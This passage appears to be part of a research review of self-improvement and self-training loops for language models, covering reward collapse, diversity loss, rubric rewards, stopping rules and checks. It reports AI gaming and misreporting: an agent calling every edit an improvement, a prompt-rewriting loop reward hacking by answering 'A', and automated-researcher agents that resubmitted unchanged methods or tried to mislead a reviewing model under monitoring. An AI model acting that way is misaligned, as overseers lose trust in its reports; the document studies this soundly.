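
### Learnable information gain

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, look for the plateau in the training data. They study loops in which a model writes its own questions as well as the answers. After each round, they fine-tune a tiny language model with 160 million parameters on that round's text and test how well it predicts the text of the next round. The learnable information gain of round $t$ is

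$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}(D_{t-1})$$

where $D_t$ is the text from round $t$, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the tiny model's average negative log probability per token after training on $D_{t-1}$. If both rounds contain the same kind of text, $C_t$ is zero. If the tiny model fits the earlier round perfectly, $C_t$ equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rounds, a measure of how much their text differs, plus the change in entropy, a measure of variety.

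In a 15-round run with Qwen3-4B on competition maths, $C_t$ reached zero in round 3. Accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. Answers were graded against the correct ones, so grading mistakes probably didn't cause the decline. Wang and colleagues argue that once the rounds repeat each other, training only concentrates probability on answers the model already favours. Huang and colleagues call this process sharpening. Correct answers that the model rarely gives then become even rarer.

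The same rise and fall appeared in a coding test and with Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy peaked at 45.2% in round 5 and ended at 37.8%. In six self-training methods, $C_t$ fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping once $C_t$ had stayed below that level for two rounds in a row gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after all 15 rounds. An ordinary stopping rule based on problems with known answers did slightly better, at 47.0%, so the main advantage of $C_t$ is that it needs no answer key.

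However, $C_t$ measures whether text is new, not whether it is good. It would also rise if a model began to write a new kind of nonsense, because the tiny model would predict that text poorly.

### Agreement as the reward

Nonsense of that kind appeared when Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to agree with itself. For each problem the model wrote 32 answers, and the most common final answer served as the correct one:

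$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer of } y \text{ matches the majority} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

During training on DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems mostly from a competition training site, accuracy on separate tests peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training with the true answers continued to improve accuracy. The drop coincided with a sudden jump in the reward.

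Majority voting helps at first because the most common answer is often right. Suppose a model is usually right on 60% of its problems. On the other 40% it is usually wrong, and its wrong answer to a given problem is always the same.

| Problems | Share of all problems | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| Usually wrong | 40% | 30% | 0% |
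| All | 100% | 54% | 60% |

On a problem that the model usually gets wrong, the wrong answer earns 1 and the right answer earns 0. Each update makes the mistake more common, which makes the next majority larger. By the end, agreement has risen from 70% to 100% but accuracy by only six points, and when the model is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer every time. Any reward based on the model's confidence has this weakness, because it scores a confident wrong answer as highly as an equally confident right one.

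This process alone would produce a plateau at 60%. Collapse occurs because giving the same answer to every problem is an easier way to agree. After the collapse, the model wrote almost random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question.

Two comparisons support this explanation. When Shafayat and colleagues took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed, training stayed stable and reached similar accuracy. Giving the same answer to every problem was no longer rewarded, because it couldn't change the labels. When they trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model came to answer nearly every problem the same way on each attempt. It then had almost nothing left to learn, so its accuracy held up. With a large supply of new problems, the model keeps being rewarded for consistent answers to questions it can't solve.

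Letting the grader change did no such harm in the experiment of Ye and colleagues, where the physicians' criteria stayed fixed.

### Collapse with accurate tests

Performance can also collapse when the reward is accurate. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to write programs, giving a reward of 1 for code that passed its tests and 0 otherwise. In a 200-step run with the larger model, the share of programs that passed rose from 25% to 81% within about 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

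That was a single run. For the main comparison, Lin trained the models in ten consecutive rounds of 20 steps and repeated most of the experiments five times. Most runs used REINFORCE, an older algorithm, with the test result directly as the reward. Others used GRPO, which compares each program with the rest of its group. With early stopping, the next round started from the best version so far and ran only three steps past the point where the previous round had peaked. The controller, a separate program, also restarted from the best version and shortened the next round after a large drop.

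| Training method | 3B, final score | 7B, final score |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| REINFORCE with controller | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO | 6.8% | 20.7% |
| GRPO with early stopping | – | 17.0% |

GRPO nearly doubled the larger model's final score, but the score still fell within a round by an average of 16.5 points from its peak, compared with 17.6 points under REINFORCE. GRPO did better mainly because the model kept more of its gains from one round to the next. Adding early stopping to GRPO helped in two of three runs, but the third scored 33–34% in its eighth and ninth rounds and then fell to zero in its last round.

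Some of the drop within rounds is probably noise, because the highest of 20 noisy measurements is almost always above the last one. The scores also depend heavily on the test problems. The 7B model scored 25.0% before training, so by this measure every method in the table made it worse. But on a different set of Python problems, the same model scored 41.5% after five rounds of REINFORCE, higher than an untrained 32B model's 34.2%.

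Many training programs penalise a model for moving too far from a reference version, but this safeguard did not help in a test with three rounds of 50 steps. The model ended each round between 7% and 10% with a fixed penalty, and ended the three rounds at 6%, 75% and 22% without one. Lin suggests that the penalty kept the model close to the damaged version left by the previous round.

Lin argues that this happens because the model becomes too specialised in patterns that earned rewards early on and loses more general coding ability. These experiments don't test that explanation, because they tracked only how many programs passed, not how varied they were.

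### Better on one try, but narrower

Accuracy on one try can rise even as a model loses abilities. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems in 40% of its attempts. With eight tries at a problem, it succeeds at least once about 98% of the time. After training, it always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four. Its accuracy on one try has risen from 40% to 60%, but its success rate with eight tries has fallen from about 98% to 60%.

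Reinforcement learning pushes in this direction because it can reinforce only the answers the model writes. If a model solves an equation correctly by algebra in 30% of its attempts and by trying out numbers in 5%, algebra is rewarded six times as often, so training makes algebra more common and trying out numbers rarer. That does no harm on similar equations, but trying out numbers may be the only method that works on an unfamiliar problem.

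Wang and colleagues measured this in their 15-round run by sampling eight solutions to each of 500 problems.

| Round | Correct on one try | Correct at least once in eight | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Between rounds 3 and 4, accuracy kept rising while the number of different solutions started to fall. That drop was small, so it's a weak warning sign by itself. By round 15, the number of different solutions had fallen by almost half, and accuracy had fallen too.

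In 2024, Wu, Li and Liu described a clearer case, which they called self-improvement reversal. According to Lin's summary, repeated fine-tuning and preference training raised accuracy on a single attempt but made outputs less varied and weakened performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The models improved mainly on easier problems.

Lin's results show why a single score can be misleading. After three rounds, a model trained with plain REINFORCE did better on Python problems than a model trained with an early version of the controller (45.6% versus 32.1%). It did worse on C++ problems (17.8% versus 24.3%), although that difference could be chance.

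### Collapse as an engineering problem

These failures may come from poor training data, in which case developers could prevent them by choosing the data more carefully. The strongest evidence comes from *Survive or Collapse* (2026), which studied models that write their own training tasks. Strictly filtering which tasks entered training kept it stable under every reward tested, including one for agreeing with the model's own answers. Without the filter, no reward kept training stable.

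The experiments also showed, surprisingly, that better data can make a bad reward more harmful. Collapse came sooner when the part of the system that wrote tasks had access to the correct answers but the part that solved them was rewarded for agreement. The proposed explanation is that clean tasks made it easier for the solver to settle on consistent but wrong answers.

Filtering can also target faulty reasoning. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) reports that the share of maths solutions with correct final answers that contained an arithmetic error or an inconsistency was often 20–40%. A filter that checks only final answers lets those errors into training, where they can build up over rounds. With no filter, Self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's outputs repeat each other, doubled from 0.32 to 0.64. Checking each step kept training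 stable, but could remove too many solutions in early rounds, when the model produced few correct ones.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes a similar build-up of errors in small models that learn tasks such as addition by training on their own answers to slightly harder problems. Majority votes among several separately trained models gave more reliable answers to train on. Multiple answers from a single model are more likely to share the same mistake, which a vote would not correct.

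Balancing easy and hard problems can also help. If a model makes eight attempts at every problem, one it solves 90% of the time contributes about seven correct solutions to the training data on average, while one it solves 5% of the time contributes fewer than one. Easy problems therefore take up more and more of the data. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) reports that extra attempts at hard problems increased the number of problems solved and improved performance, and that guiding the model through hard problems worked better than just making more attempts.

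Removing easy problems completely can also make updates unstable, even though a problem that the model solves on every attempt provides no training signal under GRPO. This happened during the training of Xiaomi's reasoning model *MiMo* (2025). The developers stabilised training by putting solved problems in a separate pool and drawing from it with a probability of 10%. Shafayat and colleagues went further and trained only on the easiest third of their problems, identified by how often the model agreed with itself. This greatly delayed the collapse, and performance came close to that of training on the full set with true answers.

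Choosing the right examples may still matter less than knowing when to stop. Wang and colleagues built a method that gives more weight to unfamiliar examples and stops when $C_t$ stays low. Removing the weighting lowered average maths accuracy by 1.1 points, while removing the stopping rule lowered it by 2.3.

Engineering fixes can prevent some collapses and postpone others, but several of them rely on a check that works for arithmetic or code and has no equivalent for medical advice. Preventing collapse also doesn't remove the plateau, since a filter can keep a model from getting worse without teaching it anything new.

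In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) suggest a deeper cause for the plateau: lasting self-improvement may require a system to have a sufficiently complete description of its own workings, which current models seem to lack. They base this on an analogy with John von Neumann's theory of machines that copy themselves. They treat collapse from training on a model's own output as a separate problem that would affect even a system with perfect self-knowledge. Their proofs cover idealised programs, and they present this requirement for language models as a hypothesis. The simpler explanation, that the grader runs out of useful information, is enough to explain the observed plateaus.

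### Loops with several criteria

Most of these experiments used maths answers or code tests, so their numbers don't transfer directly to rubrics, but some of the mechanisms probably do. In the equations of Sun and colleagues, a better initial grader raises the ceiling, so a physician's rubric should allow more improvement than the model's unaided judgement. Model-written criteria would raise the ceiling only if they improve the model's grading. Saturated criteria could also make gains level off sooner by hiding remaining differences between answers. These are predictions, because Sun and colleagues tested only overall verdicts, on maths, logic and code.

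Criteria could weaken the link between confidence and reward. If only one of four answers about ibuprofen asks about other medicines, a reward for agreement favours the other three, while a grader whose criterion is to ask about them favours that one. But when the grader has to rely on its own beliefs to apply a criterion, such as "gives a correct dose", the link returns, and each round of training can make the model more confident of a mistake.

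Specific criteria also make it harder to earn rewards with one fixed answer. The same text can't tell one user the right dose of clotting factor and ask another which country they live in. But a fixed paragraph could satisfy a general criterion such as "advises seeing a doctor if symptoms get worse" in almost every conversation. The growth of safety disclaimers in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments looks like a mild form of this.

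The closest evidence on repeated rounds with rubrics is mixed. A Qwen3 model got much worse in the fourth round with DR-Rubric's self-written criteria, but scores kept rising when Ye and colleagues used fixed criteria from physicians. The two experiments used different tasks and training methods, so we can't tell whether the source of the criteria made the difference.

The effect of rubrics on variety is harder to predict. Several criteria might preserve different strengths that a single mark would ignore, or they might make every answer cover the same long checklist. Researchers could help settle this by sampling several answers to each prompt during training and counting how many distinct good ones remain. Wang and colleagues did this for maths, but they did not test their method with a learned grader. None of these experiments compared separate criteria with a single overall mark by training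 the same model for many rounds with each, so they don't show whether separate criteria delay a plateau or prevent a collapse.

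## What outside checks add to the loop

Many of the methods that kept repeated training stable relied on an answer key, software tests or some other outside signal. Researchers can measure what such a signal contributes by changing it while keeping the rest of the loop the same.

### Training on the model's own rubric

*Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write a rubric for each prompt and then an answer that meets it. One prompt asks for advice on writing an essay, and the answer must be all in capitals and no more than 30 words long. A model using ordinary reasoning identified these requirements, checked its answer and wrongly concluded that it had met them. The model that wrote a rubric first gave a 16-word answer in capitals.

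The reward has three parts:

$$R = \alpha S(y, r^*) + \beta S(y, \hat{r}) + \gamma F$$

$S$ is the weighted share of criteria that answer $y$ meets, $r^*$ is a reference rubric from the training data, and $\hat{r}$ is the model's own rubric. $F$ rewards the right format and a list of about ten criteria, so the model can't earn full marks by setting one trivial requirement. Setting $\alpha$ or $\beta$ to zero removes one of the rubrics from the reward.

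The table shows results for Qwen3-8B-Base. The first score is an average over three instruction-following tests. The second is the accuracy of a separate grader that used the model's rubrics to judge other answers.

| Training | Instruction following | Grading with its rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 71.3 |
| Warm-up on examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.2 | 71.7 |
| Warm-up, then reference rubric | 56.8 | 74.6 |
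| Warm-up, then own rubric | 57.2 | 68.1 |
| Warm-up, then both | 57.9 | 73.6 |

The model's own rubric worked about as well as the reference rubric. On two of the tests, with a 4-billion-parameter model, it worked better, scoring 43.2 compared with 39.6 for the reference rubric and 41.5 for both rubrics together. Prompts of this kind state most of their requirements, so the model needs little outside knowledge to turn them into criteria.

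The experiment also doesn't compare the model with human experts. The reference rubrics, which Yu and colleagues call "golden", come from OpenRubrics, a dataset of synthetic rubrics. Even the model that trained only on its own rubrics had outside help from Gemini's examples and from a separate grader that had learned from the larger Qwen3-32B.

The second column shows that after training on its own rubrics alone, the model wrote rubrics that made the separate grader less accurate than before. Yu and colleagues think these rubrics had become cues for the model's own writing rather than general standards of quality. That would be a problem in a loop that used them to grade the next round. The reference rubrics improved the model's rubrics, even though the reward never compared the two directly.

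### When an agent mistakes activity for progress

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) studied a task in which the evidence of success is outside the model's output. An AI agent repeatedly edited a web app's signup pages to attract more signups. A simulator that the agent had no access to calculated the number of signups from features such as page size, text length and the number of steps.

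Each run used one of three gates to decide whether to keep each edit. The self-report gate relied on the agent's own account of the change. The judge gate used a stronger model that read the files, the changes and its earlier verdicts. The measurement gate accepted an edit only if simulated signups rose. Each gate had three runs of six edits, starting from an average of 33.3 signups.

| Gate | Accepted edits that didn't help | Highest signups | Final signups |
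|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measurement | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The zero is true by definition, so only the other two figures are informative. The agent claimed that all 54 of its edits were improvements, so its reports were useless for telling good edits from bad ones. In one run, its first three edits raised signups from 33 to 104. The next three, which included a testimonial, lowered them to 91, and the self-report gate accepted all six.

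The judge was more selective, but it accepted 40% of the edits that didn't help and rejected 37.5% of those that did. For example, it approved a new banner and a list of benefits that made the page heavier and reduced signups by 23.

On another task, success meant meeting five visible requirements, such as having exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge made no mistakes on this task, while half of the edits that the self-report gate accepted added nothing. Explicit criteria therefore seem to work well when the answer contains the evidence needed to check them. For example, a grader can tell from a reply about ibuprofen whether it asks about blood thinners, but not whether patients who read it have fewer bleeds.

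Park and Choi also ran the measurement gate with the signup figures hidden from the agent, giving it only the gate's decision on each edit. The agent still averaged 110.0 signups. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from rejecting bad edits, though three runs are too few to rule out that the figures also helped.

The size of the judge's disadvantage depends on how the researchers built the simulator, since the judge had no way to learn what the simulated users preferred. An outside check can also measure the wrong thing accurately. This one rewarded the agent for removing email verification, a change the judge had rejected because it would inflate the count with unverified signups.

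### When to stop and which version to keep

A loop with a reliable check can still waste computation or end on a bad version. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) presents a stopping rule for systems that repeatedly rewrite a model's prompt or skill without changing its parameters. In each round, the system generates a new version and tests it against the current one on the same questions.

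For question $i$ in round $u$, $X_{u,i}$ is 1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is right, and 0 otherwise. The evidence that useful progress had ended by round $s$ is

$$W_t^{(s)} = \prod_{u=s}^{t}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 + \lambda(\varepsilon - X_{u,i})\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of questions, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest average gain worth another round (0.01, or one percentage point), and $\lambda$ sets how strongly each result counts. The evidence grows when the new version gains nothing and grows faster when it loses correct answers. Correct answers gained reduce it.

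The rule starts a new count in every round so that early gains can't hide a later stall. It stops the loop when any count reaches 20. The system then estimates that progress ended in the round where the highest count began, and returns the version from just before that round.

Suppose there are 200 questions, $\lambda$ is 0.4 and new versions change nothing. Each round multiplies the evidence by $1.004^{200}$, or about 2.2, so the evidence reaches 11 after three rounds and 24 after four, when the loop stops. With only 24 questions, the loop would take 32 rounds without change to stop. The loop can therefore stop early on a small test set only if some of the new versions do worse.

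The table shows results on unseen questions for DeepSeek V4 Flash with SkillOpt, a system that rewrites skills.

| Task | Stopped at | Tokens saved | Accuracy of returned version | Accuracy after full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | round 4 of 40 | 91.6% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K | round 4 of 40 | 89.8% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| OfficeQA | round 8 of 16 | 48.4% | 32.6% | 33.7% |

The savings are large, but stopping early may reduce accuracy slightly. On GSM8K, the returned version scored 0.8 to 1.6 points lower than the full run for all three models tested with SkillOpt, though none of these differences is statistically significant by itself. On OfficeQA, the 95% confidence interval includes a loss of almost nine points.

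On a spreadsheet task where accuracy kept rising, from 37.5% to 70%, the rule correctly let the loop continue. On a maths task, the rule stopped the loop at round 8. Without the rule, the system adopted an instruction in round 16 to answer "A" without reasoning, which raised the score because "A" was often the correct option. The rule prevented this reward hacking only because it stopped the loop earlier, and it would have counted the trick as progress if the system had found it in round 3.

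Yin and colleagues tested the rule only on answers that were either right or wrong. The same formula could be applied to verdicts on separate criteria, but if the grader wrongly marked more and more criteria as met, a failing loop would look productive.

### Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of a loop in which one model improves another. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to reduce ten behaviour problems in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods.

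The score came from Petri, a tool in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour over a conversation and a judge model rates the result. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect one, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The comparison probably favours Sonnet 5, because it optimised for the same audit that produced the final score.

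People chose the behaviours and supplied the audit, the rules and the computing power. The rules excluded any solution that made one of the ten problems significantly worse, increased refusals of harmless requests or made the model more likely to notice it was being tested.

The Opus result is a single combined score. Chen and colleagues give separate scores for GLM-4-32B, an open model that Claude Opus 4.8 agents trained in a similar way for a week. The table compares the best version that passed every check with the highest-scoring version overall. Each figure is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the version closed.

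| Behaviour | Best accepted version | Highest-scoring version (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment or hate | 33% | 88% |
| Sexual content | 54% | 77% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 43% | 74% |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 17% | 65% |
| Self-harm | 13% | 58% |
| Deception | 23% | 49% |
| Help with harmful tasks | 9% | 43% |
| Child safety | 38% | 31% |
| Emotional reliance | 14% | 30% |
| Misinformation | 12% | 18% |

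The rejected version looked better on nine of the ten behaviours, but it refused too many harmless requests. Without a separate check for refusals, the loop would have selected it.

In the main experiments, Opus 4.8 agents worked on small open models, one problem at a time. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. This depended on optimising for several benchmarks at once. When one team optimised for a single test of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in its data, it closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others.

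The check on general abilities was weaker. It rejected a method only if a score fell by more than the margin of error, which was about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten reported runs, by up to 12 points, and every run passed.

Monitors also reviewed 1,601 of the agents' attempts in these experiments and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. Ten attempts used training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight tried to mislead the model that reviewed proposals. Some attempts did more than one of these. None of the 39 became a reported method. The true number could be higher, because the monitors were also Claude models and relied partly on the agents' written reasoning.

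### Choosing a check

| Check | What it can catch | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests | Programs that give wrong results on the tested inputs | Cheap to run, but someone has to write good tests | A program can handle only the tested cases |
| Reference answers | Wrong final answers | One verified answer per question | Faulty reasoning can reach the right answer, and many questions have no single one |
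| Expert criteria | Errors and omissions that the model doesn't know about | Expert time for each rubric, plus grading | The list can be incomplete, and a grader can misapply it |
| A different model | Mistakes that the two models don't share | Extra model calls for every answer or criterion | Models often make the same mistakes |
| Held-out evaluation | Gains that appear only in the training score | Questions or reviewers kept out of training | Repeated use turns it into another target |

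For the ibuprofen question, a physician's criterion could catch, at every training step, an answer that fails to ask about blood thinners. A blind comparison by doctors could also reveal that the answers had become too long to be useful, but it costs far too much to run at every step, so it makes more sense to use it only for choosing between a few versions.

Even occasional held-out checks can show when further optimisation is pointless. Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from different positions on their deception leaderboard. Lower audit scores mean safer behaviour. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. The winner did better than the mid-ranked method on the benchmark but was not measurably more honest in the audit.
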